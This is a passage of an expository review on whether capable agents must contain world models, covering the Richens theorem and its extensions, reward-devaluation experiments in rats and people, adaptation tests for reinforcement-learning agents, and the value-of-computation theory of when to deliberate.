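The simplest of their goals is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal requires the agent to meet several of these conditions in order, or to complete any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

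The agent is a policy that takes its history and a goal and returns an action. It is a "bounded goal-conditioned agent", with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal of depth n or less

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves it)

With δ = 0.2, if the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time. The definition covers any agent this competent, regardless of how it works or how it learned. Richens and colleagues point to several existing systems, including DeepLTL from 2025, that take goals of this kind and pursue new ones without retraining.

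The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the floor at A is slippery, so that trying to turn left leads to B only with some probability P, and suppose the animal can always get back to A. We give it this goal, where N is a number of attempts and k is a number we choose:

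- either start with a left turn, and then reach B on at most k of N later attempts to turn left at A;
- or start with a right turn, and then reach B on more than k of N later attempts.

The animal can't influence how often it slips. All it can do is start with the turn that commits it to the more likely alternative, so its first turn shows which alternative that is.

We raise k from 0 to N. "More than k" is usually the better bet when k is small, but it can't win when k = N, so the animal has to switch bets somewhere in between. A perfect agent switches near the median number of successes, which is close to PN, so dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of P.

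An imperfect agent can switch a little early or late. It may pick the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other, which for δ = 0.2 means a probability of at least 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44. Richens and colleagues show that this keeps the switching point within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of PN. Each attempt uses two conditions, one to get back to A and try the turn and another for the result, and the first turn adds one more, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. The error in the estimate P̂ is then

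|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the general bound is √(0.5/(50 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.11. Depth 51 means 25 attempts, and here we can also work out the possible switching points exactly. The chance of at most 11 successes is 0.345, so at k = 11 the animal has to choose "more than k". At k = 12 both alternatives have probability 0.5, so it may choose either. At k = 13 it has to choose "at most k". So it switches at 12 or 13, which puts the estimate at 0.48 or 0.52. The general bound is much looser because it has to hold for every P, n and δ.

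For P = 0.5, the bound changes with depth and failure rate as follows:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.032 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must contain an accurate model. Rare events are an exception. For an event with probability P = 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is 0.022, which is larger than P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

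Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function from the policy and its goals. This is the reverse of planning, which uses the transition function and a goal to find a policy.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The result fails for agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about any single transition probability. The agent only has to identify the action most likely to bring about a given result. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, so any record of the agent's choices is consistent with a world where all actions have the same effect and the probability of a given transition is anything from 0 to 1.

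An animal might know that turning left is the better way to reach B without knowing whether it works 90% of the time or 30%. It needs the probability only when it has to compare chains of uncertain steps.

### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this in one sense. An agent still has to learn its environment if it is trained to have a policy instead of a model, because a policy that succeeds at enough long goals determines the model. If an environment is too complicated to learn, no agent can reliably achieve long goals in it, with or without planning.

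An agent whose policy encodes a model doesn't necessarily plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A stranger can recover the map from the 48-entry table as easily as from the three rules, but an animal that uses the table only looks up its next turn.

Their experiment doesn't settle this either, because the agents they tested were planners. The agents learned a model of a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then used it to plan for each goal. The researchers recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals based on up to 50 attempts, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which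 violates the theorem's main assumption. A test on a reactive policy that learned without a model would be more informative.

### How general an agent has to be

The definition requires the same failure rate on every goal up to depth n. This is hard to meet for long goals, because small shortfalls compound over a series of subtasks, as prediction errors do in lookahead. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any suboptimal agent that chooses using only the current state and goal, no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a fixed depth and allows agents to use their history, but it means we shouldn't expect real agents to meet the definition for very long goals.

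For each transition, the proof uses only the either-or goals that test that transition. Lu and colleagues use this to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For example, an agent might know exactly how a login page works, which most tasks on a website depend on, but be wrong about pages it never needs. Their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so it checks an agent against an environment the tester already understands.

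*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers just two sequences, such as one success or s failures in a row. Suppose the agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but one success to eight failures in a row. If the agent is optimal, the success probability P satisfies (1 − P)⁸ ≤ P ≤ (1 − P)⁷, so P is between about 0.188 and 0.204.

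### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent that knows nothing can choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin and achieve at least half the best possible success rate, so a failure rate of 1/2 doesn't show that the agent knows anything. The bound on the error is also looser for random agents. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, it rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

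A further extension covers agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first action, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually make all the attempts and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It needs to know P only to choose its first action.

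Cifuentes acknowledges that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, such goals don't depend on the transitions, so the agent doesn't need to know them. A penalty for delay might also invalidate the proof.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about hidden states by testing agents on predictions of their observations. Success on these tests shows that the agent's memory distinguishes any histories that call for clearly different predictions, but it doesn't reveal the transitions, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. For fully visible environments, Nayebi proves a version of the original theorem that requires a low failure rate only on average and allows random choices.

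### When the environment changes

All these theorems concern new goals in a fixed environment. Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge. Richens and colleagues describe a case where two parts of the state always vary together and one causes the other. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever a door is open. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing whether the door switches on the lamp or the lamp opens the door, but it needs to know this to adapt if somebody rewires the lamp.

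A policy that takes only the goal and the current state as inputs can't respond to a change that doesn't appear in them. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that are given the goal but not told which of several environments they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments when it reaches that state.

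Suppose an experimenter sometimes swaps the food and the water at B, and a light in the corridor leading there shows which arrangement is in place. B looks the same either way. If a thirsty animal finds the water 90% of the time under both arrangements, then someone who could read its memory at B could identify the arrangement at least 90% of the time. A planner needs this memory as much as a reactive policy does, because it has to select the right map.

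## Experiments that change the reward and watch what the agent does

A capable policy can contain a model of its environment, as Richens and colleagues proved, without ever using it to plan. To find out whether an agent uses what it knows, experimenters can change what an outcome is worth. A revaluation experiment has three stages:

1. The agent learns which actions or cues lead to which outcomes.
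2. The experimenter changes the worth of one outcome while the agent has no chance to take those actions.
3. The agent can act again, but the experimenter withholds the outcome, so the agent can't learn from new rewards.

The stages must be kept apart because a rat that presses a lever, eats a pellet and falls ill might simply learn that pressing is bad. If it instead falls ill after eating pellets it didn't press for, pressing has never had a bad result, and the rat has a reason to stop only if it connects pressing with pellets. This is the behavioural test described earlier, adapted for animals because they can't be told about a new reward function.

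### Learning a maze without food

In an early related experiment in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, reports that the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

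A rat with no knowledge of the maze should gain much less from one reward. Under the simplest learning rule, the effect of a reward moves back only one junction per run, so it takes 14 runs to reach the first junction. A different rule could credit every turn on the route at once. But the rats that found food from the start needed many days to learn the maze well, so one reward alone doesn't seem to explain the sudden improvement.

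The experiment isn't a clean revaluation test, because the rats discovered the food by running the maze, which gave them one rewarded run before day 12. The groups without food also improved somewhat during the first ten days, so something else, perhaps getting out of the maze, may have rewarded them a little.

### Making a food worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, let some of the rats eat pellets, and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than rats whose meals and injections came at separate times. When the researchers returned the lever, which no longer produced pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed it less than the others.

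During training, the rats also received a second food whether or not they pressed. Rats with an aversion to this food had been just as ill as rats with an aversion to the food they pressed for. Comparing the two groups shows whether illness reduces pressing in general or only pressing for the food the rats associate with it.

Longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. In 1982, Adams reported that rats that had earned about 100 pellets during training stopped pressing once the pellets were devalued, but rats that had earned about 500 kept pressing. The well-trained rats behaved like an animal that keeps turning towards food after it becomes thirsty.

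Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain estimates the value of an action both by planning with a model and by looking up a stored value, and follows whichever estimate is less uncertain. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, summarise why training should shift control. A model makes good use of limited experience, but planning with it takes long calculations that add noise. Stored values are poor at first, because the brain estimates each one partly from other poor estimates, but they improve with practice. The model is therefore more reliable early in training, but the stored values may become more reliable later. This explanation is based only on accuracy, but the time and effort that planning takes could also favour stored values.

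Dayan and Berridge also suggest that an overtrained rat might still predict an outcome, but less precisely. With long training, its idea of the reward might blur from "sucrose pellet" to "tasty food", which they call "defocusing". Making the pellets disgusting would then have little effect on pressing, because tasty food in general is still worth having.

They cite a 2004 experiment by Peter Holland as a possible example. After extended training, a cue for a devalued food still made rats work harder at the lever that had once produced the food, but it made them put their heads into the food dish less often than before. The rats evidently knew the food had become bad, so they can't have kept pressing the lever because they had lost that information altogether. But a habit of pressing the lever would explain the result as well as a blurred prediction would.

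### A cue for a disgusting taste

Rats don't always know what a familiar outcome is worth in an unfamiliar bodily state. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new food. When he later tested them hungry, without giving them any food during the test, they pressed no faster. Hunger affected their pressing only if they had eaten that food while hungry before. As in the sugar-water experiment described at the start, the rats seemed to know what the lever produced but not how much better the food would be now that they were hungry.

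Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, got a different result with salt. They inserted a lever into a rat's chamber, along with a sound, and then squirted a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth through a tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. Over at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

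The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned to do this from a pleasant experience of it.

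The change was specific to salt. The rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third lever. Later that day they received the salt solution again and now seemed to like it, but this didn't make the salt lever any more attractive. Once their salt balance had returned to normal, the salt lever became much less attractive, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

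Robinson and Berridge concede that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat any lever as attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third lever stayed unattractive. Earlier experiments found similar effects without levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had drunk a bitter or sour liquid mixed with salt. When they ran short of salt for the first time, they sought out the bitter or sour flavour even when it contained no salt.

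The experiment shows that a cue's attraction can change at once. It doesn't show that rats can plan a route to salt, because pressing the lever never produced any solution and the rats didn't have to choose an action for its consequences. Robinson and Berridge note that in some other studies, rats newly short of salt didn't take actions that would have got them salt unless they had already tasted it in that state. They suggest that the results differed because their own experiment used a distinctive cue.

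### Predicting salt or re-weighting a stored value

Dayan and Berridge interpret the result as a kind of model-based prediction. The rats must have learned that this lever led to saltiness, not just to something bad. Otherwise, their new need couldn't have changed their response to this lever alone. They also needed a way to judge salt in a state where they had never tasted it. In this report's terms, the rats had a known reward function for salt that covered a need they had never felt, whereas Balleine's rats had to learn how good the new food was when they were hungry.

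Robinson and Berridge describe the change in value with a formula from the incentive salience model. The immediate part of a cue's value is r + log κ, where r is what the animal has learned and κ depends on its bodily state. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and salt shortage raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and this part of the cue's value rises to about 3. If κ rose for every cue, however, the third lever would become attractive too, so the animal still needs some way to tell which cue goes with salt.

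The incentive salience model leaves room for a simpler way to do that, which Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, worked out. Beren Millidge is the researcher who distinguished direct from amortised optimisation. In this model, an animal learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt. It then weights them by its current needs mᵢ:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

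Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1 and a stored sugar value of 0. If salt has a weight of −1 in the normal state, the lever is worth −1. When the rat runs short of salt, the weight changes to +1, and so does the lever's value. The rat doesn't need to predict what happens after the lever appears, because it has already stored how much salt to expect in total.

This method is close to the successor features from the previous section, but it stores less than a full table of predicted visits. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of reward, the agent stored 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for a table that predicts visits from every square to every other. The two methods did equally well when the valuable object changed.

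Millidge and colleagues argue that adjusting behaviour to bodily needs is too basic to depend on elaborate planning. Fruit flies do it without a cortex, the part of the mammalian brain that many researchers associate with planning. The researchers' simulation reproduces the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats, but it assumes that rats have a built-in salt value function, and they scaled that function's output to match the data. The simulation therefore shows only that stored values could explain the result.

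Millidge and colleagues also looked for separate reward types in the brain. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, which the brain can use to update its values. In recordings from one monkey, 7 of 19 dopamine neurons responded differently to cues for juice and for banana, and the monkey's preference between them did not explain the difference. The result fits the theory, but they call it preliminary because the sample was small.

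Dopamine also responds quickly to revaluation. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) fed rats until a food lost its appeal. A cue for that food then released less dopamine, even before the rats had experienced the two together again. The researchers conclude that both model-based and model-free processes control dopamine. The quick drop rules out an ordinary stored value, but both a planner and an animal with re-weighted values would show it.

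The salt experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the lever came immediately before the salt. The explanations make different predictions when a cue is followed by an intermediate event that leads to the outcome, and the experimenter changes what follows that event.

### Changing the reward or changing the route

Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this idea to test people in 2017. Participants first learned two chains of states, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6, one of which ended in a larger reward.

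In the next stage, participants started from states 3 and 4, so they had no new experience of states 1 and 2. In one condition, the rewards at states 5 and 6 changed so that the other chain became better. In another, the rewards stayed the same, but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Participants then chose between states 1 and 2. In both conditions, they should have reversed their original preference.

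An agent that relies on stored predictions of future states, such as successor features, adapts to new rewards but not to new routes. Here, practice starting from state 3 doesn't correct the agent's old prediction that state 1 leads to state 5.

| What the agent uses | After the rewards change | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Old choice | Old choice |
| Stored predictions of states, with new rewards | New choice | Old choice |
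| An up-to-date model when choosing | New choice | New choice |
| Stored values that a model has since updated | New choice | New choice |

People adapted to changes in both rewards and routes, but did better when the rewards changed. Someone relying only on stored predictions would not have adapted to new routes, and a perfect planner would have handled both changes equally well. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with some use of a model.

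When the routes change, the Reward Bases model makes the same wrong choice as an agent that uses stored state predictions, because its stored totals for state 1 depend on the old route. A version of the salt experiment with an extra step between the lever and the taste could therefore test the model in rats.

### The two-step task

The most widely used test of planning in people changes the rewards a little on every trial. In 2011, Daw and colleagues had 17 people make about 200 pairs of choices. The participant first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to one pair of further options, P, 70% of the time and to another, Q, 30% of the time. Option B had the opposite probabilities. The participant then chose an option from the pair they had reached and might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout the experiment.

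Trials with a rare transition help show whether a learner is using a model of the task. Suppose someone chooses A, arrives unexpectedly at Q, and wins. A learner that repeats rewarded choices becomes more likely to choose A again. A learner with a model raises its estimate of Q and recognizes that B is the better way to get there. For example, if the estimated chance of winning at Q rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while P stays at 0.5, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57.

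Participants tended to repeat a first choice after a win, but less so if the win followed a rare transition. Daw and colleagues interpreted this as a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Many later studies used the task to measure how much of each a person uses.

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a learner can show the model-based pattern without planning. It might instead learn a fixed rule such as "after a win at Q, choose B; after a win at P, choose A". Following this rule requires remembering the last trial, but not predicting the result of any action. This explanation is most plausible for animals, which often practise the task for weeks.

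People who plan can also be mistaken for people who partly repeat rewarded choices. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in 2020 that this can happen when people plan with a wrong model of the task, such as one in which the buttons or the positions of the pictures affect where a choice leads. When the researchers explained the task more fully, with a story that gave reasons for the rare transitions, participants behaved almost entirely like planners. So at least some of the apparent mixture of planning and repeating rewarded choices in earlier experiments may have come from confusing instructions.

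There is also evidence that the two kinds of learning affect each other. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) adapted the task so that an irrelevant feature appeared when people made a choice, and asked them how much they liked the feature. Their ratings changed with later rewards, but how they changed depended on whether the chosen action was the one they ought to have taken. A feature unrelated to winning shouldn't matter to a planner, so the result suggests that people used a model to adjust stored values, much as background planning does in artificial agents.

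### Attempts to give people habits

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that long training turns people's actions into habits, as it does in rats. People who had trained for three days kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day responded less.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by training people for longer. Two were independent attempts to replicate the 2009 result. The others used different tasks, in which participants worked for rewards or to avoid something unpleasant. In all five, more training did not make people less sensitive to a change in an outcome's value.

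These failures don't show that people lack habits. A few days in a laboratory may be too little time to form them, and participants who know they are in an experiment may think about actions they would take automatically at home. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in 2019. Their participants practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols, and then the researchers changed some of the correct keys. People pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but those with a lot of practice often pressed the old ones when they had to answer very quickly.

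Hardwick and colleagues changed which response was correct, not how much an outcome was worth, so their experiment wasn't a devaluation test. It does suggest that a well-practised response can be ready before a person has worked out a better one. If so, that response won't show up in an experiment with no time limit.

### Local changes for artificial agents

In 2020, Harm van Seijen and colleagues adapted these experiments for artificial agents. In their local change adaptation (LoCA) test, the reward changes in one small area, and the agent has to adjust its behaviour everywhere else. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test and applied it to more agents.

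Each environment has two places to finish, T1 and T2. T1 lies in a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave without finishing. At first, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, and the agent trains from starting points throughout the environment. The researchers then reduce the reward at T1 to 1 and start every training run inside its zone. The agent finds out that T1 has become worse, but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. An adaptive agent should work out that T2 is now the better choice from nearly everywhere outside the zone.

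A corridor with four places shows what this requires. The places are a, b, c and d, with T1 to the left of a and T2 to the right of d. Only a is in the zone, so an agent that steps from b to a can't come back. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Place | Before the change | If the agent updates only a | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.62 |
| c | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1.8 |
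| d | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2 |

Suppose the agent updates only a and then chooses by looking one step ahead. At c it prefers b, which has a higher stored value than d. At b it goes back to c, because a is now worth only 1. It moves back and forth between b and c and never collects a reward. At d it could reach T2 in one move, but it goes to c instead, because 0.9 × 3.24 is more than 2.

Deeper lookahead helps only when it is deep enough to outweigh the outdated values. Going from c to T2 takes two moves and scores 1.8, but a five-move plan that wanders and ends at b scores 0.9⁵ × 3.6 = 2.13. The agent has to look six moves ahead before going to T2 scores highest.

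Wan and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a small grid world where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. They compared three agents that learned models and stored their estimates in tables. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted:

- An agent that used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states learned to go to T2. The news about T1 could spread to places it hadn't revisited.
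- An agent that updated only the state it was in failed, because it was always in the T1 zone during the second stage.
- An agent whose model predicted two steps ahead also failed, although it updated randomly chosen states.

The two-step model failed because it depended on the old policy. It predicted where the agent would be two steps after an action, and the agent's habits during training had determined the second step. In the corridor, an agent that moved from c to d would usually have gone back to c on its way to T1. Its model would therefore predict that moving right from c leads back to c, and rarely to T2.

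The two failing agents did even worse than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly wandered and got nothing. So using a model to revise only some of the stored values can be worse than revising none.

### Why well-known planners failed

Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero did not adapt effectively even in simple environments. Wan and colleagues think this is partly because MuZero updates its value function only for states on the paths it has taken. Its search then relies on outdated values for all other states.

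Two other well-known agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, had to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets, seeing only images of the arm. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions each time it has to act, while DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy in advance. Neither adapted when the reward changed, so the failure wasn't specific to one way of planning.

The researchers found the cause by mapping the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted for each position of the arm. DreamerV2, like many such agents, learns from a store of past experience. When the store still contained experience from before the change, the model kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the researchers instead emptied the store at the start of each stage and refilled it with a few random runs, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet's predictions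 went wrong in similar ways. Such forgetting is a common problem in neural networks, because training on some inputs also changes their outputs for others.

A simpler agent avoided the dilemma. Wan and colleagues modified linear Dyna, an older method that plans in the background, to update the values of recently visited states. Each feature in its model covered only a small part of the environment, so new experience near T1 had little effect on its predictions elsewhere. The agent adapted almost perfectly in a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, even with random disturbances. When the researchers replaced its linear functions with neural networks, the agent again struggled to adapt. With longer training in the T1 zone, it completely forgot the reward at T2.

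In 2023, Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed this problem with a fairly simple change to the store of experience. They made each new observation replace only old ones from nearby states, which removed the outdated rewards around T1 and kept the observations from everywhere else. With this change, versions of PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network Dyna agent all adapted to local changes. Their earlier failures therefore came from how they maintained their models, not from a general limit on planning with neural networks.

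### Finding out why an agent passed or failed

Agents in LoCA experiments aren't told the new reward function. They have to notice the change, correct their reward predictions, keep the rest of their model intact and then find a new policy. Failure can come from any of these steps. PlaNet and DreamerV2 predicted rewards poorly. The table-based agent that updated only its current state had the information it needed to find the new route, but didn't carry the new value back to enough other states.

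When an agent fails to adapt to a changed reward, experimenters can look for the cause by giving it the new reward function directly. If it then adapts, its problem was learning the new rewards. If it still fails, the fault must lie in its transition model, its stored values or its search. For animals, the nearest equivalent is to let them taste the food in their new motivational state before the test, as Balleine did.

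An agent that passes the test may have worked out the answer during it, or may have revised its stored values between the second stage and the test. In four experiments published in 2014, Samuel Gershman and colleagues found evidence that people revise their stored values by using a model to replay and simulate past experience. Changing the length of the gap before the test, or giving people a distracting task at different points, can help show when the computation happens.

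To rule out a memorised answer, the experimenter has to choose a reward that training didn't cover. For this reason, experimenters put rats into a state of salt shortage they had never experienced. Even that doesn't rule out a policy built to handle the new case, since evolution may have prepared rats for a shortage of salt.

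## When deliberation repays its time and computation

Planning can help an agent find a choice that better fits the reward function, but it takes time and energy. While an animal at a junction compares routes, it isn't eating, and a predator may be getting closer. It should therefore plan only when it expects to gain more from a better choice than it loses by planning.

### The value of a computation

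Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard definition of this trade-off in 1991, which later work such as Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, credits to them:

Value of computation = E[value of the best option after computing] − value of the present best option − cost

Suppose option A is worth 0.6, and option B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. B averages 0.5, so an agent that doesn't deliberate picks A. A calculation would reveal B's exact value, and the agent would switch if that value were above 0.6. This happens with probability 0.4, and the switch then gains 0.2 on average, so the calculation is worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 before accounting for the time and computation it uses. If A is worth 0.95 instead, the agent switches only 5% of the time and gains 0.025 on average when it does, so the same calculation is worth about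 0.001.

When A is worth less than 0.5, the agent currently chooses B, and the calculation helps by showing that B is worse than it seemed.

| Value of A | Choice without computing | Chance that computing changes it | Average gain from the change | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
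| 0.95 | A | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

If the calculation carries a penalty of 0.01, it is worth doing when A's value lies between about 0.14 and 0.86. Higher stakes widen this range, because multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the benefit by 100 and leaves the penalty unchanged. But if no result could change the choice, the calculation has no benefit, however high the stakes are.

### Choosing what to compute

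A search program can use the same formula to decide which positions to examine. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes a program for the board game Othello that repeatedly picks the computation with the highest net value, which is its expected benefit minus a penalty for computing time. When no computation has a positive net value, the program stops and plays the move that looks best. It ignores any position whose value couldn't change which move looks best.

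Russell tested the program against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves only when they provably can't affect the result. Against an opponent that looked six moves ahead, the program won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to measure its playing strength, but it examined about a sixtieth as many positions. These counts leave out the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine.

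The program judges each computation as if it were the last one before acting. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), an earlier study of Othello, showed that this assumption does not always hold, although the program in that study still beat alpha-beta.

An agent that considers one computation at a time can fail to deliberate when it should. Suppose A is worth 0.7 and the agent can learn about B only by simulating it. Each simulation succeeds or fails, B's value is its true success rate, and at first every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One success raises the agent's estimate of B from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still below 0.7, so a single simulation can't change the choice. Two successes raise the estimate to 0.75, which is 0.05 more than A. This happens a third of the time, so trying for two successes adds about 0.017 to the expected reward.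 If each simulation reduces the reward by 0.001, the agent should start simulating, but it never will if it evaluates each simulation separately.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but not too late, because whenever it recommends computing, the best policy computes too. They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. If A is worth 0.6 and each simulation of B carries a penalty of 0.001, that limit is 0.08/0.001 = 80 simulations.

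A sensible agent can still exceed the limit in a particular case. Suppose A is worth 1/2 and B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. One simulated success and one simulated failure of B return the agent to its original beliefs. If simulating B was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again, however much computation the agent has already used.

Hay and colleagues use this theory to criticise a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses simulations by a rule designed for slot machines, where, as in Demski's example, each pull costs money. The rule steers simulations away from moves that look poor, although simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. It also doesn't specify when to stop simulating and act.

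### Deciding whether to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that had to justify every computation would face the endless regress described earlier.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied agents whose surroundings change while they think, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the agent either acts on its current plan or spends the step improving it. Lin and colleagues proved that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning itself, so the extra time doesn't grow exponentially. But finding the schedule still takes appreciably longer than solving the original planning problem, and the agent may have to solve that problem to find it. The agent must also divide its time between planning and scheduling, which is a new problem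 of the same kind.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) treats the division of resources between deciding how to think and carrying out the solution as something to optimise, since both draw on the same supply. Most researchers use an approximation. At every step, Lin and colleagues' agent decides whether to continue thinking by assuming that it will think for at most one more step. Other agents, such as those of Lieder and colleagues, learn beforehand which computations tend to be useful, so they only have to apply a stored rule when they act.

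A more radical approach doesn't require the agent to justify each thought. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program its hardware could run. For the animal in the four-box maze, such a program might be "turn left twice when hungry, and plan otherwise". The animal never works out whether this rule is worth following. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) sets out a similar theory, in which the decision-maker chooses a whole program and the utility accounts for the resources used to run it.

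A designer or evolution still has to find the program, but this can happen before the agent acts, which amortises the choice of when to think. As with other amortised choices, a rule that was right can become wrong when the rewards change.

### Habit and planning in animals

Rats in a maze sometimes pause at a junction and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing. The pauses become rarer with training, which suggests that the rats deliberate less as the route becomes familiar.

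Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain this with a version of the value of computation. In their model, the habit system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. The animal uses these distributions to estimate how much it would gain from knowing an action's exact value, and it assumes that planning would supply that value. It plans if

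value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of planning

The right-hand side is the reward the animal gives up while it thinks. If exact knowledge is worth 0.08 and planning takes one second, the animal should plan when it usually earns 0.05 per second but not when it earns 0.1.

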